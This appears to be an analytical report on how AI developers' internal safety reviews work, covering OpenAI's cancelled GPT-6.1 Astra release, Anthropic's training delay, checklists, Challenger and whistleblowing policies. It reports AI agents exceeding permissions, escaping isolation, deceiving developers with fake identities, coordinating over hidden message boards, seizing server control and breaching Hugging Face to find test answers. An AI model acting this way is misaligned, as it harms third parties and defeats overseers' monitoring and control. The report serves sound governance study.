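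The trade-off described by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, arises because a model that learns to keep going may also learn to get past obstacles that are there for a reason. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a company's customer records, and the system denies it access. A lazy agent immediately stops and reports the problem, even if reading the instructions would have solved it. A persistent agent reads the instructions, but it might also look for a colleague's password. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.1 was not good enough at distinguishing these two kinds of persistence.

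Scrapping Astra 6.1 hurt OpenAI, especially so close to its developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Jackson pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems and that OpenAI would have known this.

Other factors limited what OpenAI lost by the decision. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI lost an improvement but kept its main product. It also planned to build later versions on the same underlying model, so most of the work remained useful. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers got a better model only about a month after the planned date.

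A company can make it easier to stop a release by arranging a fallback in advance. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, its staff realised that they would have little time for safety tests. According to an OpenAI representative's account in the Sun Journal, they agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that it had already tested. Reviewers can refuse a model much more easily if a refusal doesn't cancel the launch. However, a fallback doesn't give them more time for tests, and it helps only if the older version is safer.

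Public alarm made it even easier to refuse the release. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its isolation from the internet and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system flagged the incident after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models. The agent was not GPT-6.1, but the incident followed the breach of Hugging Face and the discovery that an OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health database. Altman and Amodei had both called for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI would have found it hard that week to defend releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its permissions.

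OpenAI could have found political allies for a release. CBS News noted that Trump had called fears about AI endangering humanity a "hoax", and that others warned a slowdown would help China. Even so, OpenAI had more reason to worry about an incident than it would have had a year earlier.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows who first proposed holding the model back. Jain gave the explanation, which suggests the safety staff had a good deal of influence, and Beaumont attributed the concerns to the company's researchers. OpenAI has not said whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended against release or whether the SSC was involved. As far as the public record shows, management agreed with its safety staff and decided to hold the model back.

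Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but did not want to rely on it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that people needed a way to find out how the company had reached its decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and thought it strange that anyone would debate releasing it. He also noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that, it is difficult to tell whether OpenAI was unusually careful or did what any responsible company would have done.

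Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, published the day OpenAI announced its decision, make the second explanation more plausible. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. OpenAI refused to release a new model that overstepped its permissions but kept selling an older one with a similar fault. Withdrawing a product that customers already depended on would have cost far more than cancelling one they had never used, though the decision may be defensible if the new model was clearly worse.

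### Anthropic's delay to its next training run

Anthropic delayed a model at an earlier stage, before training began. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects would continue.

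He announced two other measures. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The release pause is more relevant here than the research delay because it holds back products that customers could buy.

Anthropic no longer had a binding promise to pause, so no rule forced it to delay the release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay, and there is no public sign that the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust demanded it. The commercial pressure was considerable, because Anthropic's shares had begun trading only eleven days earlier and its rivals had not agreed to wait. But Amodei had been arguing publicly for a slower pace for months. Investors knew this when they bought the shares, and the company would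 have looked insincere if it had never slowed down.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, which makes the eventual training run more productive, and other developers can carry on as before.

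This estimate is a good reason to doubt that one company's six-week delay gives society six more weeks to prepare. It is less convincing as a criticism of the delay itself, which was meant to improve Anthropic's security and alignment. The delay could be worth far more than 2 or 3 days if the more than 100 employees Anthropic moved to safety projects fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the model. Otherwise, the main benefit to Anthropic will have been favourable publicity, in exchange for a little lost time. Outsiders can judge this only if the company reports what those employees finished.

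### Committees, managers and public alarm

The table compares the six main cases.

| Case | What was promised | Who had authority | Commercial or public pressure | Decision | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Joint review before first release | The joint safety board on paper, Microsoft in practice | Microsoft's plans for Bing | Microsoft ran the test without approval | What the board did when it found out |
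| Axon's Taser drone, 2022 | Advice from an ethics board | Management | Demand for a response to school shootings | Axon announced the drone, then paused it | How far the resignations caused the pause |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Internal approval of what chatbots may say | Legal, policy and engineering staff, under the chief executive | More engaging chatbots | Staff approved the rules; Meta removed parts after press questions | Zuckerberg's role |
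| SSC delays, before May 2026 | A board committee that can halt releases | The SSC | Unknown | The committee formally requested two delays and caused others | Models, dates, reasons and cost |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A high bar for safety and alignment | Management, as far as is known | October launch and developer conference | OpenAI cancelled the release | Whether a committee asked for this |
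| Anthropic's training run, November 2026 | No binding promise to pause | The chief executive | Rivals and new shareholders | Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks | What the delay will achieve |

Only one of the three cases of restraint clearly involved a committee. Managers appear to have made the other two decisions, which supports the view that executives sometimes put safety ahead of commercial interests. But these decisions provide little evidence about what happens when executives want to go ahead and reviewers don't. In the India and Axon cases, the companies went ahead with something reviewers had advised against or had not approved.

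Management's two decisions also came within about two months of each other, after a series of alarming incidents. In the running example, a delay would cost the company $40 million and avoid $60 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear $6 million. Suppose that public alarm changes both sides of this calculation. Customers are more patient and some rivals slow down too, so the delay costs only $20 million. Courts and customers are also ready to punish an incident, so the company expects to bear a third of any harm instead of a tenth:

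- Cost of waiting: $20 million
- Company's share of the avoided harm: 1/3 × $60 million = $20 million

The company now loses nothing by waiting, so a careful chief executive and one who cared only about money could reach the same decision, and the committee's powers would hardly matter. If the alarm fades and the earlier figures apply again, waiting would cost the company $34 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic may still have been sincere. People inside both companies may have been alarmed for the same reasons as everyone else, and better evidence of danger should make a company more cautious. OpenAI's staff also learned from the incidents what to test for. But neither decision can show that the company would hold back a profitable model when the public wasn't alarmed.

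The SSC's delays may be the best evidence that an internal body can restrain a company without the influence of public opinion. OpenAI did not announce them, so it could not have expected much praise for them, and they became public only because Kolter had to testify. We would need only a few more facts, such as the length of each delay and what management had wanted, to tell whether the delays were also costly.

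Timing makes it hard to compare the good cases with the bad ones. Microsoft's test and Axon's announcement both date from 2022, before any leading developer had published a safety framework and before OpenAI's SSC existed. Companies may have learned from those failures, in which case the later cases are a better guide to the future. Meta's rules, which were in force until August 2025, are evidence against steady improvement. However, they dealt with a different kind of harm, and a company may guard against cyberattacks but still neglect the risks to lonely teenagers.

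### Why the public record is misleading

Six cases are a very small, non-random sample, and failures are more likely to become public than successes. When a review body quietly stops a release, there is usually nothing to report, because the company has no reason to tell customers that its new model failed a test and the reviewers have got what they wanted. A failure can become public if somebody is hurt, a reporter finds a document, or an unhappy employee talks.

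Suppose a company's review body faces 40 conflicts in which stopping a release would be costly, and it stops 30 of the releases. If five of its ten failures leak but only three of its 30 refusals become public, outsiders will probably conclude that the body usually gives in, although it stopped three-quarters of the releases.

The distortion can also go the other way and make the company with the worse record look better. A company may announce refusals that make it look responsible and use confidentiality agreements to keep failures quiet. For example, a weaker body might stop only ten of the 40 releases. If the company announces half of those refusals and one in ten of its 30 failures leaks, outsiders hear about five refusals and three failures.

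Both kinds of distortion have probably affected what people know about OpenAI. Kokotajlo's complaint about India was the only specific one in the New York Times report, and Microsoft's denial made even that complaint look doubtful for a time. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that agreements with the company prevented employees from saying more. The SSC's delays stayed private, although disclosing them would have helped OpenAI's reputation.

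A committee can prevent a release without any record of a refusal, even inside the company. If engineers know that the committee will reject a model with weak safeguards, they may fix the safeguards or drop the model before the committee sees it. A voting record that contains only approvals therefore doesn't show whether a committee is very effective or would approve anything.

Lawsuits are a less biased source of evidence than leaks or announcements, because a court can order people to disclose facts, flattering or not. The Musk trial produced both the testimony about the SSC's delays and the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, and New Mexico's lawsuit produced Meta's messages. But lawyers choose what to ask for, and people usually sue companies they think have done something wrong.

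Regular disclosure would be better. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain, in its first annual report on its mission, when and how the SSC had required safeguards or delayed a release. A company could publish, a year late if necessary, how many models each body reviewed, how many it delayed or rejected, and how long the delays lasted. It should also list every release that went ahead against a reviewer's advice. Rivals would learn very little from such a late summary.

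Companies could still inflate the count by recording every minor postponement as a safety delay. An outside auditor could check this by comparing the launch date management planned before the review with the actual date, and by reading the reviewers' reasons. With several years of these figures from several companies, people could see whether delays become rarer as launches become more valuable.

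## Does routine strengthen review or empty it?

Most of a review body's work involves no open conflict. A team writes its report, the model passes its tests and the release goes ahead on time. When review becomes routine, people rely on standard forms, tests and deadlines and give each case little fresh judgement. They also rely on these habits for smaller choices, such as whether to let a test keep running after a warning.

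Supporters of routine argue, with good reason, that a standard test works the same way whoever is on duty and however much the sales staff want the launch. If every team has to complete a form, others can see when one skips it. Routine is also quick enough to apply to every model, whereas a committee that debated each release from first principles would soon fall behind. The main objection is that people stop looking for anything the form leaves out and come to think that filling it in is the job.

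### Committees that judge the same study differently

Research ethics committees, which rely heavily on judgement, can reach different decisions on the same application. *Consistency in decision making by research ethics committees* (Angell et al., 2006) compared decisions on 18 applications, each reviewed independently by three English committees. The committees agreed on 11 and disagreed on seven. Their agreement scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. With so few applications, the margin of error was wide enough to include agreement no better than chance.

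In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green and colleagues (2006) followed a single low-risk study through review at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs sites. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 sent it to a full committee and one rejected it as too risky. Two sites required changes that increased the risk to participants. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals.

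If an AI developer's reviewers varied this much, a release could depend on who was available that week, and a team with a weak case could wait for lenient reviewers. The 43 sites all worked under the same federal rules, so shared rules don't guarantee consistent decisions. Tests with pass marks fixed in advance would do more to make decisions consistent, but if a test misses a danger, every reviewer who relies on it will miss that danger too.

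### A checklist that worked in eight hospitals

The surgical safety checklist is probably the best-known example of a successful routine. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items are simple, such as confirming the patient's identity and having everyone introduce themselves.

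*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries adopted a surgical checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

Ontario then told its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could easily explain, and complications barely changed. The results fit a reduction in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not the halving in the earlier study.

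The hospitals' different starting points may explain part of the difference. In the 2009 study, deaths fell most clearly at the four sites in poorer countries, while the fall at the richer sites was too small to rule out chance. That study also had no control group, so other improvements could have contributed. Ontario's hospitals may also have completed the checklist without really using it. They reported almost perfect compliance, but Lucian Leape, a surgeon known for his work on medical errors, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that this was unlikely. The eight hospitals in the 2009 study had volunteered and had local teams to introduce the checklist, whereas Ontario's hospitals had to use it and publish their compliance rates.

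An AI developer's 100% completion rate for safety reports is weak evidence of good review. It would be more useful to know how often a report led someone to change the model, the safeguards or the launch date.

### Automated review at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI made automated tests the standard first step in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It said new training methods let it release better models more often, so it needed "scalable evaluations" that could keep up. The slower studies described earlier, which OpenAI calls "deep dives", check whether the automated results are right. If a model stays below the preset scores, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend taking no further action. OpenAI also expects most releases to reuse earlier safeguards, with little new testing of them.

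This is sensible when a new model closely resembles the last one, and it leaves experts more time for models that don't. However, an automated test can detect only the kinds of danger that its designers had in mind. A test of hacking ability, for example, may give an accurate score without revealing that the model has been cheating. Someone therefore has to keep asking whether the tests are still the right ones. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that the company hadn't updated it for 17 months.

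In the same version, OpenAI shifted priority from safety drills to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards. Red-teaming is a better test of whether a filter works, but it gives staff little practice in deciding how to respond to an alarm outside working hours.

Meta planned to go further with its ordinary products by soon automating up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). These assessments cover matters such as privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false information. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it reached billions of users. Under the new process, a product team usually completes a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then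 confirms that it has met the requirements.

Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human experts for new and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. According to the documents, however, it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated work if humans oversaw it. But Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks, and that product managers are neither privacy experts nor rewarded for acting like them.

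Routine could strengthen review or empty it, depending on how well the company sorts its cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 product changes carry a serious risk. Reviewers who spend an hour on each change catch 60% of the risky ones, or 12. If they instead spend ten hours on each of 100 changes selected by questionnaire, they might catch 90% of the risky ones they see. They would then catch more than 12 only if the selection included at least 14 of the 20. If it included ten, they would catch nine.

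Meta has made this sorting harder to trust. Human review is no longer the default there, and the product teams that largely decide whether to ask for it are judged partly on how quickly they launch.

The example also assumes that reviewers spend the time they save on harder cases. In October 2025, Meta reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, the executive responsible for product compliance, described a move away from "bespoke, manual reviews". Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* reports that Protti said technology could now handle routine processes. If the remaining reviewers had only five hours for each change and caught 75% of the risky changes they saw, 16 of the 20 risky changes would have to reach them to match the old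 result.

Meta hasn't published figures showing whether the new process misses more problems than the old one did. Human review at Meta didn't always catch problems either, since several departments approved the chatbot rules that allowed romantic conversations with children.

### Why engineers take some forms more seriously than others

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), a small study, offers some evidence about how people treat compliance work. Simon Jarvers is the AI governance officer of a startup that makes AI tools for industrial training and has about ten people in development and related roles. In November 2025, eight of his colleagues took part in a 90-minute workshop, the most time the company's leaders would spare. They discussed 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act and placed them on a chart by impact and effort.

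The engineers liked the requirement to keep automatic logs because logs would also help them trace faults that customers reported. They found that their product already told users when they were dealing with AI, so the disclosure requirement needed little more than a written record. They were much less interested in technical documentation, whose value beyond compliance they called "negligible". They thought formal risk management mainly served auditors, since they already looked for risks when they tested and corrected their code.

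After the workshop, seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements competed with product improvements for time and resources. Some had still become more positive about governance, and one now saw it less as a "necessary evil".

This is weak evidence about large developers. Jarvers was studying colleagues, the company's products didn't fall into the Act's high-risk categories, and nobody knows whether the change in attitude lasted. But the result fits the experience with surgical checklists, in that people seem to do a step properly when they can see what it is for. A developer could therefore design one record that helps engineers find faults and gives reviewers their evidence. It can't simply drop the forms that engineers dislike, because, as Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos note, outsiders need evidence to oversee an organisation that has its own interests.

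### How NASA got used to damaged seals

People can also complete every step conscientiously and still reach a terrible decision. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records and interviewed people involved for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule.

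Engineers first saw O-ring damage, which the design did not allow for, after the shuttle's second flight in 1981. They studied the problem, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk in the formal review before a later flight. When more damage appeared, they judged it against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision seemed reasonable given the last one, but after several years NASA was accepting a fault that it would probably have refused to fly with at the start.

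In 1985 NASA placed a formal restriction on launches because of problems with the booster seals. A manager then waived it before each flight, including Challenger's final one. The waivers followed the procedure, so the restriction had little effect beyond adding paperwork.

The forecast for Challenger's launch was much colder than for any earlier flight. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The engineers felt they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe to fly, although in a normal review the contractor had to show that it was safe.

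They also presented their evidence badly, because they concentrated on flights with damaged seals. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights, it found damage on all four with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of about 20 warmer ones. The data for this comparison already existed, and if the meeting had started afresh, someone might have asked for it.

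Vaughan studied one accident, the loss of Challenger, and knew how it ended. Routine also doesn't explain everything, since the engineers who objected the evening before the launch plainly hadn't got used to launching in the cold. But her account suggests how schedule pressure can affect a review without anyone ordering a reviewer to give in. She argues that this pressure had become part of how people at NASA normally judged what was acceptable.

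### The decisions before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face. The company was testing how well the models could attack software, and the AI agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. They attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents accessing the internet against the rules. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded to this warning sooner. On Saturday, 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents in a cyber test that were using an internal server as a message board and a route through the network. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the on-call staff still let the test continue.

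Tracing the alert to a cyber test probably reassured them, because such a test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like an attack. But this explained only where the activity came from, not why agents that should have been working alone were helping each other.

After the server crashed late on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and spent two days fixing the weaknesses they had found. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had reached the internet again by the early hours of 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

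The responders treated the crash as a security fault, and by that standard they did a reasonable job. They found the hole, fixed it and told the software's maker. The leaders in charge did not know the message board existed or what it meant, although other staff had seen it in May and again in June. OpenAI had most of the facts it needed, but they were spread among people dealing with different problems.

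A broader discussion before the restart might have covered why the agents kept looking for ways out. One reason was that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Before restarting, OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks or told the agents to stop and report when they got stuck.

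No public evidence shows that a launch date influenced the decisions of 27 June or 7 July. Pausing a test for a few days would also have cost much less than delaying a product, although OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a release needs. The incident suggests that review can fail even under fairly weak commercial pressure, because staff mistake a new problem for a familiar one.

Outsiders still know little about how the staff reached these decisions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore didn't cover the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

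### Which review covered those decisions?

As far as outsiders can tell, no safety committee reviewed either decision. The Preparedness Framework ties review mainly to deployments, and the model responsible for most of the incident was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The framework does cover some agents that only staff use, and it lets OpenAI choose a model for review during development if forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk. OpenAI hasn't said whether either provision applied to this model. The framework's fast track for urgent risks didn't help, because someone first has to recognise that a risk is urgent.

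OpenAI also had a written procedure for detecting, sorting and responding to critical safety incidents, in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May. But it apparently had no clear rule about who had to approve a restart. In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation, as OpenAI (2026) announced when it disclosed the incident on 21 July, but the harm had already occurred.

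The safety reviews that OpenAI now requires between research, internal deployment and external deployment would probably not have covered these decisions by themselves, because the model stayed in the research stage throughout. Reviews between stages can miss a danger that develops within a stage, especially when a company tests a model for months before anyone proposes to use it.

OpenAI's other new rules are better suited to the problem. When its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule uncertainty is enough reason to stop. Routine strengthens review here because a tired employee on call no longer has to build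 a case for stopping.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company made the estimate after studying the incident in detail. The system may do less well with new kinds of misbehaviour.

The containment failure on 20 September was an early test of the new approach. The training run continued long after the alarm. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. In July it had restarted its cyber tests within three days of the crash. The company has since built a control system that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, so any future delay is likely to come mostly from people deciding whether to give that order.

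### When routine should give way to full deliberation

Routine suits decisions that staff make often, understand well and can easily reverse, such as running standard tests, keeping records and checking small model updates. Stopping a test can also be routine, because an unnecessary pause usually does little harm and staff can end it. Restarting after a serious warning needs more thought, because whoever approves it assumes the company understands what went wrong.

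A decision should go to people who will consider it afresh when something new comes up, a near miss occurs, someone requests an exception, or a deadline changes.

Novelty is the hardest of these to recognise, as the June alert shows. A company could make it easier by asking the staff on duty to name an earlier case with the same cause and a known explanation, and to treat the event as new if they can't. Challenger shows why this isn't enough, because by 1986 NASA's engineers had plenty of earlier cases of damaged seals. A problem that returns after a repair, or gets worse, should also count as new. Reviewers should compare it with the original standard as well as with the last case they accepted.

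A near miss is easier to identify if staff judge it by what could have happened. The crash on 4 July did little damage, and OpenAI fixed the server within days. But agents being tested had taken control of part of the company's own infrastructure. If a human employee had done this, OpenAI probably wouldn't have let that person return to work just because the server was running again.

Each request for an exception can look harmless, so whoever decides should see how many similar exceptions the company has already allowed. The person who wants the exception shouldn't be the one who grants it. A restriction that managers have waived six times in a row is no longer working, and the company should either enforce it or openly argue that it was wrong.

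When a launch is moved up or a model arrives late for testing, the review body should decide before anyone sees the results which tests it can shorten. Otherwise the team will tend to drop the slowest tests, which are often the in-depth tests that would show whether the quick ones can be trusted.

Any member of staff should be able to call for full deliberation, and nobody on the team that wants to go ahead should be able to cancel it. Meta's process, by contrast, largely leaves the choice to the product team. The discussion need not be long. For the restart on 7 July, a two-hour meeting of security staff, alignment researchers and the people who had seen the message board might have been enough. They could have used the methods described earlier for weighing a single case, and recorded what would make them stop the test again.

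Some of these discussions will prove unnecessary, but holding them can still be reasonable. If a two-day halt costs $500,000 and a serious escape would cost $100 million, the halt is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of an escape by more than half a percentage point. Even 200 two-hour meetings a year with five people each would take 2,000 working hours, roughly one full-time job.

Lost attention is a bigger concern than lost time. If 200 meetings in a row end with a decision to continue, people will expect the next one to end the same way and will treat full deliberation as a formality. A company can reduce this risk by dropping triggers that never reveal anything and by holding the kind of drills that OpenAI gave less priority. It could stage a convincing warning on a weekend, without telling the staff on call, and see whether anyone stops the test.

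## Can reviewers disagree with management and keep their influence?

An employee who stops a test will have to explain the decision, often to a manager who wanted the results and helps set their pay. Every form of internal review depends on people in this position, because a committee, board or regulator can act on bad news only if someone reports it.

According to the research on organisational silence that Frimpong summarises, employees keep quiet because they think speaking up is risky or because they think it won't work. A ban on retaliation helps with the risk, but it does little for someone who expects management to acknowledge their concerns and proceed anyway.

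### What responsible-AI staff told researchers

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on making AI products fairer or more accountable. The interviews took place in late 2019, before any leading developer had a safety framework. Eleven of the interviewees did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone.

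Several of them said people listened to their concerns because they were senior. Performance reviews mostly rewarded work that brought in revenue, so volunteers struggled to get credit for this work. Some risked their careers to investigate possible bias in models that were about to launch. In several cases, the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had done this.

Rakova and colleagues then presented early findings at a workshop, where several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. This would protect a lone reviewer's influence, but it would be unworkable at a large company. If 1,000 employees each independently objected to one safe release in 1,000, they would block 63% of safe releases. It makes more sense to let any employee force a proper discussion and give the veto to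 a committee.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a later study by Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), reports similar findings from interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly but often had no time for changes that might delay a launch. One former intern had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by preventing it, and never saw any. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on; the same intern had three bosses in three months.

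Another interviewee, whom the study calls Dave, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the one who had to tell a team to cancel its launch, and nothing protected him if he did. Others adapted by avoiding words like "ethics" and offering to help teams make a better product. That works when the safer product is also the better one, but it leaves a reviewer with little to say about a dangerous product that customers will love.

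Neither study can show how common these experiences are. Both found many of their interviewees through personal recommendations. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The most frightened employees may not have taken part, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Staff who test models for dangerous abilities now have a more formal role than most of these interviewees did, because a release under a safety framework depends on their reports.

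Reviewers may also have more to lose. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses why staff might censor themselves when outsiders check a company's compliance. It raises particular concern about companies where everyone profits from a release or a rise in the company's value, so an objection also costs the reviewer's colleagues money. Staff may also fear that speaking to outside reviewers breaks their confidentiality agreements, so the paper recommends that companies explain exactly what employees may share.

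### Where a report goes at OpenAI

Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds that a launch team left a failed test out of its report. The Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, January 2026) encourages staff to discuss safety concerns through normal channels first. If that feels uncomfortable or doesn't work, the tester can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. The line accepts anonymous reports, and Compliance can use it to ask the tester further questions without learning who they are.

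The next steps depend on how OpenAI classifies the report. Intentionally breaking a safety policy is misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It also checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and takes the findings to the appropriate manager. That manager helps settle any discipline. The tester should normally get an update within 30 days.

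If the omission looks like a gap in the launch process, it is an "AI Safety Concern", and OpenAI does not treat the review as a formal investigation. Compliance and relevant experts check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They can close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The policy sets no deadline for these steps.

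Compliance can't redo every safety decision that an employee dislikes, so it is reasonable for it to focus on who decided and what they knew. But the tester could be right that a release is too dangerous and still fail to change the decision, because the people with the authority to make it had seen the facts and disagreed. Compliance may also handle a report of a dangerous model less thoroughly than a report of a false expense claim.

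The policy has no separate route for a complaint about the chief executive. Compliance would have to notice the conflict of interest and decide whether to involve directors, although its staff work under the chief executive. This has been a problem before. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators who examined Altman's conduct after his dismissal in 2023.

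Current and former AI employees have asked for a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the board and regulators, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. OpenAI could give staff a route to the board by letting them send reports directly to the chair of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

### Where a report goes at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names, and can choose between at least two recipients. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update to its noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy, which it had released internally the month before. The update added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who have noticed something odd but don't want to accuse anyone.

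The company promises to investigate promptly and document its findings. Every quarter, it must update the board on reports of possible breaches, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. Directors can therefore ask about complaints that managers rejected, whereas at OpenAI, Compliance can close a safety concern without telling the board.

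Anthropic's process covers less than OpenAI's policy, which covers any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) pointed out that an earlier version of Anthropic's process dealt only with breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and left other misconduct to unpublished policies. This limit matters more now that the company has dropped its commitment to pause. An employee who thinks a release is reckless may be unable to report it under this process because it breaks no rule.

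The scaling policy requires complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to go to a board member, but it has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive. The two approve risk reports together, so many complaints about a release would concern both of them. The chief executive and his sister also sit on the board. The rule would therefore protect staff better if it required complaints to go to a director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

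### How much a ban on retaliation is worth

Both companies forbid retaliation. OpenAI's definition includes demoting someone or reducing their responsibilities, as well as subtler acts such as repeatedly isolating them. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager who resents an objection can describe the punishment as feedback, and the employee would have to show otherwise.

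*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI only 25% for its speak-up culture in December 2025, because the company's framework guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. The January policy promises both, but AIWI warns that internal policies usually create no legally enforceable rights, and most American technology workers have contracts that let their employer dismiss them at will. The California law described earlier provides some of the missing legal protection.

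AIWI also cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to the authorities. If 95% of whistleblowers reported internally, they would make up about 95% of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

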